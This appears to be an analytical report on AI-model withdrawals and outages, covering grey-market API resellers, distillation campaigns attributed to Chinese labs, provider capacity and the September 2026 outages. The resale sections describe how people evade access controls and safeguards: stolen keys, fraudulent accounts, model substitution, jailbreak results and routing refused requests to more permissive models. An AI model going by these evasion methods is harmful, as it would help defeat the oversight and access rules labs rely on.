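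| Where users went | Chinese labs, Azure, proxies | Other hosts, Gemini, own keys | ChatGPT, GPT-4.1, Gemini | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini |
| Time to switch | Unknown | Immediate for Gemini | Three days for StateChat's announced switch | Over six months for classified systems |
| Main loss | OpenAI's models, for those without Azure or a proxy | Claude for free users; reliable capacity for others | Newer knowledge and custom tools at State | Disputed |
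| Return of access | None from OpenAI directly | About six weeks, for paying users | Five weeks | None so far |

How long a switch took depended more on whether an approved substitute was ready than on the length of the notice. The State Department had almost no notice and named a new model within three days, while the Pentagon took longer than the six months it was given. StateChat could run on GPT-4.1 straight away, but on the Pentagon's classified networks someone first had to clear and install a competitor's model. A bank or hospital with strict rules about where its data may go would probably be in the Pentagon's position, even if its software could switch models in seconds.

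Where users had notice, it helped them avoid a gap in service. Developers in China could test a domestic model while their OpenAI keys still worked, and Maven could keep running on Claude until its replacement was ready. Anthropic also cooperated, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had discussed a "smooth transition" with the Pentagon, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon had set its own deadline, so nothing switched off when it passed. In an emergency halt, the old model would stop whether or not its replacement worked.

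All these users also found rival providers eager to serve them. Chinese labs gave away tokens, and OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon in the same few days that Anthropic lost its own. In an emergency involving a danger common to all frontier models, governments might restrict the rivals too, or the rivals might hold back out of caution. The US government had already asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 during the June withdrawal.

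The rivals could absorb these customers because the customers were few compared with the labs' total business. GSA's AI deals cover about 3.5 million federal employees, according to Will, and only some of them used Claude. Windsurf was a single coding tool, yet it could not find enough Claude capacity elsewhere at a few days' notice.

A full halt of the lab would also cut off the workarounds each group had. Developers in China had proxies and Azure, Windsurf's free users had their own API keys, and the Pentagon official had a subscription at home.

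## Unofficial resale of API access

Many people whom the labs refuse to serve buy access from unofficial resellers, often for 10 to 30 percent of the official price. Resellers make it very hard for a lab to cut off one group of users while serving everyone else, but they cannot supply a model that no host is running.

### Suppliers, resellers and buyers

Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* divides the market into three layers. Suppliers collect accounts in bulk by registering them, buying them from their owners, or stealing access. Resellers pool these accounts, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and spread their customers' requests across the pool. Buyers include students, professors, hobbyists, tech workers, companies, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale and sell to individuals on the shopping site Taobao.

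Almost nobody runs the whole supply chain, so when a lab shuts down one reseller, the suppliers still have accounts to sell, the customers still want Claude, and a replacement can start quickly. Chinese law also favours small operators. AI services in China must register and pass a security assessment, which resellers typically have not done. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that most go unpunished but that the risk of punishment grows with the size of the business. A market of many small resellers is harder for a lab to close than one with a few large ones.

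Resellers use much the same software as ordinary gateways. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 resellers, which it calls shadow APIs, and found that 11 ran on One API or programs derived from it, mainly New API. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026), which summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, describes both programs as legitimate tools for spreading requests across a pool of API keys.

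Resellers serve different customers from OpenRouter and disclose less about where requests go. OpenRouter tells its customers which provider answered. Zhang and colleagues counted a service as a shadow API only if it sold closed models in regions the lab had barred, used its own credentials and did not document where it sent requests.

Nobody has measured the whole market, but some of its customers can be identified from published code. Zhang and colleagues looked at papers from two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose code called a language model's API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API. By searching other public code for those addresses, they found the 17 services in 187 papers by December 2025. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the labs restrict access. Researchers who publish their code are an unusual group, so these figures show that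 using resold access is common among them but don't measure total use.

Buyers have little protection. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration. Four have since closed and left their customers without access.

### How the price falls

According to Qian, resellers typically charge 1 yuan for usage that officially costs $1, which is about 14 percent of the official price at about 7 yuan to the dollar. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, found discounts that sometimes reached 70 to 90 percent. Kirk works for Okta, which sells login security.

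Some of the saving comes from shared subscriptions. Anthropic sells a plan for $200 a month, and a heavy user gets far more usage from it than $200 would buy through the API. Suppose the plan yields usage worth $2,000 at API prices. A reseller who divides it among ten buyers at $30 each collects $300 and keeps $100. Each buyer gets $200 worth of usage for 15 percent of the API price. Resellers also buy other people's unused quota and exploit discounts meant for companies and universities.

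Some resellers use free credits, which are cheaper still. Anthropic has given new API accounts $5 in credits, and Amazon's cloud offers new customers $100 in bonus credits. Kirk describes a reseller that used these Amazon credits to sell access to several Claude models. A mistake in its settings revealed that it had nearly 900 active users. Another reseller claims to use start-up credits, which can reach $100,000 at Anthropic and $350,000 at Google. A reseller has to register the accounts but pays little for the credits, so it can sell them at almost any price and still make money.

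Other resellers pay for accounts with stolen cards, or use API keys and login sessions stolen from infected computers. In April 2026, a software architect received a bill for $25,000 of AI use that he had not authorised, and one organisation's bill reached nearly $1 million before it stopped the fraud. In August, someone posted on the messaging service Telegram data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta found that the data included thousands of working login sessions for technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys. Qian could not determine how much of the resale market depends on theft.

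A reseller can also send requests to a cheaper model and put the expensive model's name on the answers. GLM-5.2 costs about a tenth as much as Fable 5. A reseller that charged 30 percent of Fable 5's price and answered with GLM-5.2 would keep two-thirds of its revenue and would not need a Claude account. Buyers might notice only that the answers to difficult questions were worse.

The advertised discount can be misleading even when the model is genuine. Resellers that keep moving customers between accounts lose the cached text, so customers pay the uncached rate for text that Anthropic would have reread cheaply. For example, an agent's history might cost $2 to read at the official rate, but only 20 cents from the cache. A reseller that charges 10 percent of the official rate but provides no caching would also charge 20 cents. At 30 percent, it would charge 60 cents, three times as much as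 an official account with caching.

Resellers can also sell their customers' conversations. Every prompt and answer passes through the reseller's server, and the records of a programming agent contain real code, the model's steps and results that people have checked. Another lab could use these records as training data. Qian reports that several Chinese developers have said the discount only attracts customers and the real profit comes from the logs, but Qian could not confirm how often resellers sell them.

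Anthropic has since alleged two specific cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It says the Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges with Claude. It also says the Chinese lab MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax created it to collect training data. A reseller with that purpose could afford to sell access at a loss.

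### What buyers receive

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services between September and December 2025, choosing popular ones with a wide range of models. They tested the same eight models at each service, making 24 combinations of reseller and model. The models came from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and did not include Claude. They sent identical questions to the resellers and the official APIs and averaged the scores over three runs.

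The largest drop came on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official API but only about 37 percent through the resellers. On a test of legal reasoning, the same model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. In mathematics and science, one reseller's scores averaged only 2.64 points below the official ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through another reseller on problems from a mathematics contest.

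The researchers tested only three of the 17 services, and their identity test indicated that all three were serving the real Gemini 2.5 Flash. They suggest the resellers had turned off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. The three services matched the official API's answers at nearly the same rate, between 49.57 and 49.65 percent, possibly because they shared a supplier or a setting, but the scores alone are not enough to identify the cause. Qian, however, cites the medical result as evidence of model swapping and describes the study as an audit of all 17 services.

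The resold models also responded differently to jailbreaks. With one jailbreak technique, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers had a harmfulness score of 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers. With another, one reseller's version of GPT-5 mini scored 0.04, twice the official score. Developers therefore cannot rely on a lab's published safety tests to predict how a resold model will behave, and researchers who test a model through a reseller may draw wrong conclusions about the original.

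### How fingerprinting works and where it fails

The identity test is a kind of model fingerprinting. Researchers send a set of questions to known models and record the answers. They then send the same questions to the service being tested and measure how far its answers are from each model's. The model with the smallest distance is the best match. This works because models differ consistently in how they word their answers and what they include.

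In 11 of the 24 combinations, the best match was not the advertised model. In another three, the advertised model was the best match, but at an unusually large distance. Some mismatches suggest that customers got a cheaper model. One reseller's GPT-4o mini, for example, matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. But two resellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of these resellers charged about seven times the official price, presumably to customers who cared more about access than about saving money.

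To check the test's accuracy, the researchers built six services, three honest and three that secretly used another model. The fingerprints were right 96 percent of the time. They wrongly flagged honest services in 3 percent of trials and missed substitutions in 5 percent. With a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average (24 × 0.03 = 0.72), so test error is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches.

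However, the accuracy figures may not hold for models missing from the fingerprint records, because fingerprinting matches any such model to the closest one on record. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on the mathematics contest. Zhang and colleagues would have expected a much larger gap from a model of that size. The resellers may have been using a stronger model that was not in the records.

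A matching fingerprint can also give false reassurance. The fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash looked normal at all three resellers even though its medical score had collapsed. A close enough imitation could also pass, and a reseller can switch suppliers after a test. The study found no relationship between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, so paying more may not protect buyers, although 24 combinations are too few to rule out a relationship.

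Fingerprinting could help investigators check claims that a reseller still has a model that its lab has withdrawn. They would need answers recorded from the official model before the withdrawal, because they could no longer query it for comparison.

### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated more than 13 million of these, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

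The labs used commercial resellers. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Such networks of accounts spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and the cloud hosts, so Anthropic cannot stop them by banning accounts only on its own service.

Anthropic's September report has larger numbers and covers seven labs. The table lists the five labs for which Anthropic published a count. The daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that their counts cover May through July.

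| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

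These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February total. The difference isn't a reliable measure of how much the practice grew, because the two reports cover different labs and periods, and Anthropic had added new ways of detecting it in the meantime.

All these figures are Anthropic's own claims about its competitors. In February, it said it had traced each campaign to a lab using internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that online commentators were sceptical and pointed out that Anthropic had faced accusations over its own data collection. It had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts existed.

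Critics challenged the evidence more directly in July. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers said such claims lacked evidence, and that some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations. China's commerce ministry has also called US officials' distillation accusations groundless, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

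Anthropic and the White House describe reseller networks as tools that a few labs use to copy American models, but Qian argues that these labs are only a small part of a much larger market of ordinary users. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the network that Anthropic described in February served labs and unrelated customers at the same time. Shutting down such a network to stop distillation would also cut off many programmers who only wanted cheap access to Claude.

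### The claim that Moonshot answered with Claude

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. It says Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, from people who thought they were using its Kimi models. Most of these requests went to Anthropic's Opus models, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training, and that DeepSeek similarly forwarded some of its customers' programming requests.

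Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the allegations, and DeepSeek did not reply to an inquiry sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). The commerce ministry had rejected US accusations of distillation before Anthropic published its report, so the ministry's statement was not a response to the claim about Kimi.

Anthropic can see which requests reach its servers, and it says that some of them contained Kimi customers' private data, including working passwords for several Chinese companies' systems. That would be strong evidence that Moonshot forwarded the requests. Anthropic cannot directly see what appeared on customers' screens, and it does not explain how it established what they were shown. The forwarded requests came to about 30,000 a day, but it is unclear how much Moonshot relied on Claude, which 林 notes would depend on those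 requests' share of its total traffic.

If the claim is true, a firm that used Claude and kept Kimi as a backup may have been relying on Anthropic for both. Its failover could still have worked if Anthropic were halted, because Moonshot could have gone back to answering with Kimi, but the answers might have differed from those the firm saw when it tested the backup. An organisation that switched from Claude to Kimi to keep its data away from Anthropic might have been sending the data there anyway.

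### How the market responded to stricter rules

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 stopped Chinese companies from buying Claude openly through foreign subsidiaries. They then had to give up Claude, hide their ownership or find another seller. Some probably turned to resellers, but there is no public count. Anthropic found tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts within six months of the rule, but without a comparable count from before September 2025, it is unclear how many resulted from it.

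The rule also depends on Anthropic knowing who owns a customer. Anthropic attributes the shell company to MiniMax, but the two had no obvious link.

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian. This led to a trade in verified identities, some of them from people in poorer countries. These people may face legal trouble if someone later uses their documents or faces for financial fraud.

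The checks do not seem to have made resold access much more expensive. Qian still found prices of about 10 percent of the official rate after the checks began, and Kirk reported discounts of up to 90 percent in September. These prices suggest that accounts did not become scarce, but only weakly, because a reseller that has lost most of its Claude accounts can keep its prices low by secretly using a cheaper model.

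Anthropic has reported several cases in which access resumed after a ban. In February, it wrote that a new account replaces each one it closes. When it later banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In May 2026, it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude, but the operator returned within days.

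Bans can nevertheless raise a reseller's costs. The $200 subscription that yields $2,000 worth of usage over a 30-day month provides about $67 worth a day. The table shows what that usage costs the reseller if Anthropic closes the account early and gives no refund.

| Days before the ban | Usage at official prices | Reseller's cost as a share of the official price |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $2,000 | 10% |
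| 10 | $667 | 30% |
| 5 | $333 | 60% |
| 3 | $200 | 100% |

If Anthropic closed a reseller's accounts within three days, the reseller could not undercut the official price without losing money. Bans have far less effect on a reseller that runs its accounts on free credits or stolen cards, because it has hardly any money to lose.

Closing accounts one at a time is also slow. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts carried an average of about 56 of the forwarded requests each, so banning one would have removed about 0.02 percent of that traffic. Anthropic says it now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together.

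Banning an account may not stop the person whose misuse led to the ban. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic can close that account, but each customer can take the same work to another reseller. Qian warns that this weakens safety measures that rely on recognising repeated misuse by the same person. If a user splits a harmful task between several resellers, each account shows only part of it.

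### Selective denial and full withdrawal

Selective denial fails against resale because the lab has to find every account a reseller might use. If Anthropic had caught 99 percent of the 20,000-account network, the other 200 accounts would still have worked. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts carried nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. At that rate, 200 accounts could handle about 170,000 a day.

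In a full withdrawal, the hosts stop running the model for all 20,000 accounts, so the lab does not need to know which ones belong to resellers. More accounts, verified identities or lower prices would make no difference.

Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, is an intermediate case. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, although it found campaigns against its generally available models. It may have missed some attempts. But so few accounts have access to Mythos 5 that resellers have little chance of getting one, and a network of thousands of fake accounts would be no use.

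Resellers that offer several labs' models can stay in business after losing access to one lab's models. A customer in China who loses Claude can switch to a GPT model at the same reseller, often with the same key and balance, even though both labs bar customers in China. Resale can therefore defeat a halt that was meant to keep models of a certain capability from people the labs refuse to serve.

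Anthropic found this kind of fallback on the life scientists' platform, whose operator sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic also says that Z.ai tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American lab's leading model.

A reseller that secretly sells another model under the withdrawn model's name does not get around the withdrawal, even if its customers believe it has. The substitution can also mislead outsiders. For example, a government might see the withdrawn model on sale and conclude that a host had ignored its order.

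Stolen keys are a more serious exception when the halt leaves out one host. A stolen key gives the thief the same access as its owner, so it works for as long as any host still serves the model to that owner. Anthropic describes a case in which criminals stole an AI key from a company they had broken into and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a lab closed its own API but one cloud company kept running the model, keys stolen from that company's customers would become the main supply for resellers.

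When Amazon cut off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, stolen Amazon keys stopped working for that model too. The risk returned on June 26, when some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, because a key stolen from one of them might then have worked for that model. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos in the cases it investigated up to August, so there is no sign that anyone used a stolen key in this way.

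Answers that resellers have already saved also remain available after a model is withdrawn, and a lab can train a new model on them. According to Qian, Hugging Face hosts several collections of Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning whose source is unclear. Anthropic says its own experiments show that this kind of training, called distillation, can pass on abilities useful for biological or cyber attacks even when the transcripts contain little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. The new model would probably be weaker than the original, but the original's developer could not withdraw it.

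### Resellers during the June withdrawal

Resold access to Fable 5 should have ended on the night of June 12. The evidence is indirect. Resellers depend on the same hosts as everyone else, and none is known to have kept the model running. Resellers also had only three days to build a business around it.

The networks had no reason to close, because their accounts still worked for every other Claude model. They seem to have stayed busy, judging by Anthropic's figures. The campaigns it attributes to Alibaba and Moonshot ran between May and July and targeted Opus models that the order did not affect. Z.ai sent 770,609 exchanges with Opus 4.8 through one of its systems over ten days in June, although Anthropic does not say whether this was before or after the withdrawal.

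During those 18 days, a customer who requested Fable 5 from a reseller could have received an error message or another model under Fable 5's name. Resellers would have been tempted to substitute Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, because both were much cheaper and customers could not compare the answers with the real model's. A reseller's website listing Fable 5 in late June would therefore not have been good evidence that the model was still running anywhere.

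## Whether the remaining providers can carry the displaced traffic

A provider with no spare computing power has to refuse new users, even if their software can easily switch to it. The remaining providers could probably take over all the traffic of a small provider that stopped, but if the largest one stopped, they would have to turn most of its traffic away at first.

### A simple capacity model

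Let s be the halted provider's share of all requests, and h the other providers' headroom as a fraction of their own load. The others carry a share of 1 − s, so they have room for an extra h(1 − s). Dividing that by the displaced traffic gives the fraction they can absorb:

fraction absorbed = h(1 − s) / s, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose users send 100 requests a second and every provider can handle 15 percent more than its current load. If the halted provider handled 10 of those requests, the others handle 90 and have room for 13.5 more, so they can take all 10. If it handled 40, the others handle 60 and have room for only 9 more, or 22.5 percent of the displaced traffic.

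| Halted provider's share | Absorbed with 5% headroom | With 15% headroom | With 50% headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 40% | 7.5% | 22.5% | 75% |
| 60% | 3% | 10% | 33% |

If the remaining providers can carry 15 percent more traffic than they do now, they can absorb all of a halted provider's traffic only if it handled 13 percent or less of the total. To replace a provider that handled 40 percent, they would need to be able to carry 67 percent more.

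The model rests on these assumptions:

- All displaced users try to switch at once and send as many requests as before.
- A request needs as much computing on the new model as on the old one.
- Displaced users go wherever there is room.
- The remaining providers keep serving their existing customers in full.
- The computers that ran the halted models stand idle.

Displaced users might instead crowd into one provider. Economists call the fraction of a product's lost customers who move to a particular rival the diversion ratio, and *Demand for LLMs* (2025) estimated such ratios from three months of OpenRouter usage. Suppose the halted provider had 20 percent of the load, provider A has 50 percent and provider B has 30 percent. If A and B can each handle 15 percent more than their current load, together they can absorb 60 percent of the displaced traffic. But if nine in ten displaced users choose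 B, B fills up while A still has room, and the two absorb only about a third. Software that tries A after B rejects a request would recover most of the difference.

Headroom also changes with the time of day. A provider that could serve 15 percent more traffic at its busiest hour could serve 130 percent more when its load is half as large. A firm that can summarise its letters overnight might therefore find capacity when a programmer working at noon cannot.

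Providers rarely publish their headroom, so the true figures are uncertain. Datadog's figures on rate limits suggest that spare capacity was already scarce in March 2026, even though no provider had been halted. Anthropic's share of total load is also unclear. If rivals had 15 percent headroom, they could absorb 70 percent of Anthropic's traffic based on its 17.6 percent share of OpenRouter's tokens in late June, but only 8 percent based on its 65.1 percent share of spending on Vercel's gateway in July.

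### Who gets served when capacity runs out

In the example where the halted provider carried 40 percent of the load, the remaining providers can serve 69 of every 100 requests. The other 31 go unserved, and which customers lose service depends on the providers' rules.

Rate limits would mostly protect existing customers. A provider usually gives established accounts higher limits than new ones, so existing customers could carry on as before while displaced users shared the remaining 9 requests. Without such limits, every request would have the same chance of being answered. Displaced users would then get 69 percent of their requests answered instead of 22.5 percent, but existing customers would lose 31 percent of theirs. Retries would add to the load in either case.

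Providers could also serve customers with large contracts first. If these customers made 50 of every 100 requests, including requests from displaced firms that already had a contract with a second provider, all 50 would be served. The remaining capacity would cover only 19 of the other 50, so small customers would get 38 percent of what they asked for.

Providers could raise prices until demand fell to what they could serve. If customers kept their total spending constant, prices would have to rise by about 45 percent. A well-funded criminal group could afford the increase more easily than a student could, so a shortage would not necessarily stop the uses that worried the government.

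### The outages of September 3, 2026

On the morning of Thursday, September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about 75 minutes of one another. The table combines times from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), the analyst Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026) and Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026).

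| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:26 am | Anthropic began investigating errors on several Claude models |
| 9:30 am | Grok began failing on the web, in mobile apps and through its API |
| 9:41 am | Anthropic identified the cause of its errors |
| 10:43 am | A routing error began to block some users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| 10:45–11:15 am | Complaints and failed API requests rose for Google's Gemini |
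| 11:17 am | OpenAI applied a fix |
| 11:25 am | Claude partly recovered |
| 12:16 pm | The errors on Claude ended |
| 12:55 pm | OpenAI declared its incident resolved |
| Shortly after 1 pm | Grok's traffic returned to normal |

Anthropic's most capable models were among those affected. Cornelißen lists Mythos 5 and 5.1, Fable 5 and 5.1, and Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5. The smaller Sonnet and Haiku models are not on the list, so an application that used one of them as a fallback may have kept working. Anthropic's notice listed its own API and applications but not Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon runs Claude on separate systems. Switching to Claude on Bedrock may therefore have worked better that morning than switching to another lab's models.

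Google never reported a Gemini incident. *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage* (Lyon, 2026) quotes one user who called Gemini 3.8 Flash the only coding model still available. Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now* reported that the search service Perplexity also seemed to be working. The coding tool Cursor offers several labs' models but still confirmed an outage caused by the failures of Grok and Claude, 9to5Google reported.

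### Coincidence, shared dependency or overflow

No public account has established a common cause for all three failures. Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare showed no broad outage at the time, according to Tauschek.

Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. Their problems began within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company behind Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic is one of the company's customers, paying $1.25 billion a month for capacity at the Colossus data centres under agreements made in May 2026, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026).

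The error messages fit this explanation. Claude's users received the code for an overloaded service, according to an AI-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). A lab that suddenly lost some of its computers would return that code even if demand stayed the same. But SpaceXAI did not name the affected partners, and Anthropic blamed only an "infrastructure issue", according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

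Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for OpenAI's part. OpenAI reported 14 incidents in January 2026, according to IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report January 2026* (2026). At that rate, the chance of an OpenAI incident starting during any given three-hour Claude outage is about 5 or 6 percent. All 14 were minor, so an unrelated failure as large as the one on September 3 would be less likely. But January's average includes nights and weekends, when services tend to fail less often.

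Traffic displaced from Claude and Grok could also have contributed to ChatGPT's failure. People who could not reach those services had more than an hour to switch to ChatGPT before it failed. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 170 active users of AI chatbots used an average of 2.83 services each, and only 17.6 percent used just one. Extra traffic can expose a routing fault, but such faults can also occur without it, and OpenAI is not known to have reported a surge.

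The timing of Gemini's failed requests is the best sign that it received displaced traffic. Failures rose from about 10:45 to 11:15 am, which closely matches the 34 minutes between the start of OpenAI's routing error and its fix. During that half-hour, users of the other three services had few alternatives to Google. A fault in a network used by both OpenAI and Google could have produced the same pattern, and only the companies' traffic records could show which explanation is right.

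### What other outages add

A similar overlap occurred in June 2024. ChatGPT had trouble for almost three hours one Tuesday morning, while Claude and Perplexity had shorter problems, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Users leaving ChatGPT could have overloaded the smaller services, but the report gives no traffic counts.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether rising demand or broken infrastructure caused an outage. Claude had a major outage in 2026 while its popularity was surging, but Improve the News' *Claude AI Suffers Major Outage Amid Popularity Surge* (2026) includes the competing explanation that a fire at an Amazon data centre in the Middle East caused it.

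The network-testing company Ookla measured disruption by counting the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of user complaints. Across four major AI applications in the United States, these days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Claude accounted for 39 of them. It had fewer users in early 2025 and drew almost no complaints then, so some of the increase is probably due to more people being able to complain.

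IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports that failures at cloud companies caused a significant portion of AI downtime. In October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of Amazon's databases spread through its cloud for more than 14 hours. Tauschek lists ChatGPT among the services it disrupted, even though developers still had to use Microsoft's Azure for most OpenAI services then. A firm that compared AI providers only by the name of their cloud host would have missed ChatGPT's dependency on Amazon.

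Two suppliers can also depend on a third company. In June 2025, a faulty update disabled many Google Cloud services. Several Cloudflare services, including one that runs AI models, also failed because they relied on outside storage that went down during the outage. A firm that used Google as its main supplier and Cloudflare as its backup could have lost both.

Two studies of incidents in Microsoft's AI services differ on what causes them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause in the company's language-model services. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later study of severe incidents, attributed about 60 percent to the inference engine, the software that runs a model and produces its answers. An infrastructure failure is more likely to affect a backup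 provider too, because competitors are more likely to share a network or a data centre than an inference engine.

### How often two providers fail together

A provider that works 99.5 percent of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. If two such providers fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.5 percent of 0.5 percent of the year, or about 13 minutes.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that stops both at once:

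- **Shared failures:** one tenth of 43.8 hours is about 4.4 hours a year.
- **Independent failures that happen to overlap:** 0.45 percent of 0.45 percent of the year is about 11 minutes.

Together, these come to roughly 4.5 hours, about 20 times as much as with fully independent providers. Adding a third provider would almost eliminate the 11 minutes but would not reduce the 4.4 hours if the same cause stopped all three. A firm in that position would gain more from a backup in a different data centre and network than from another lab's model in the same building.

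Real services have uptime close to the 99.5 percent in the example. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 90-day uptime of 99.64 percent for ChatGPT and 99.4 percent for Claude's website. The Claude API was less reliable earlier in the year, at about 99.05 percent over the 90 days to late April, according to Uptime Intelligence's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026).

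On September 3, the incidents at all three labs overlapped for 93 minutes, from 10:43 am to 12:16 pm. That is about seven times the simultaneous downtime expected in a year from two independent providers with 99.5 percent uptime each. Some requests still got through, so the comparison exaggerates the loss, but the overlap is a reason not to multiply failure rates as if the labs failed independently.

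### The gateway as a shared point of failure

Customers who use a gateway add a shared point of failure, because when it goes down they lose access to every provider behind it. Suppose a firm uses a gateway to reach two independent providers, each of which is down 44 hours a year. Both providers would be down at the same time for only 13 minutes a year, but a gateway that works 99.9 percent of the time would be down for almost 9 hours. The firm would still have much less downtime than with one provider, but nearly all of it would come from the gateway. OpenRouter's failure in August 2025 lasted 50 minutes, almost four times as long as the two providers would be down together in a year.

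Gateways can also damage requests without going down. Pandey and Singh (2026) found in *FailureAtlas* that the most severe gateway failures return a success code and pass every standard health check. In their stress tests, one fault lost part of a conversation's history and another corrupted the instructions for a tool call. An agent missing that history could pay the same refund twice. Their catalogue has only five entries, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

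A gateway's security matters as much as its reliability, because it may hold a firm's API keys for every provider. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, the self-hosted gateway, in a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other organisations install). Asplund reports that one LiteLLM customer, Mercor, allegedly lost 1 terabyte of source code, 3 terabytes of customer data and secret API keys.

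Stolen keys can cut a firm off from its main provider and its backup at the same time. Suppose the letter firm keeps keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and a host of DeepSeek V4 Flash in one gateway, and an attacker copies all three. The firm has to cancel every key, and its program stops until someone installs new ones, even though all three providers are working. Keeping one backup key outside the gateway would let the firm continue.

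Asplund expects customers to respond to such attacks by moving to a few trusted, professionally managed gateways. That might reduce thefts, but one gateway's failure would then interrupt many more firms.

### Why a deliberate halt differs from an outage

In an outage, the provider tries to restore service. Ranganathan and his colleagues found that Microsoft's engineers eased many incidents by sending traffic elsewhere, rebalancing machines or adding capacity. A lab that fully withdraws its model has to keep it off all those machines, so users depend on other models from the start.

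The length of the interruption also changes what users need. The letter firm could have held its letters until the afternoon on September 3, but not for the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. A halt that lasts weeks, however, gives other providers time to add computers and users time to find ways to make fewer requests.

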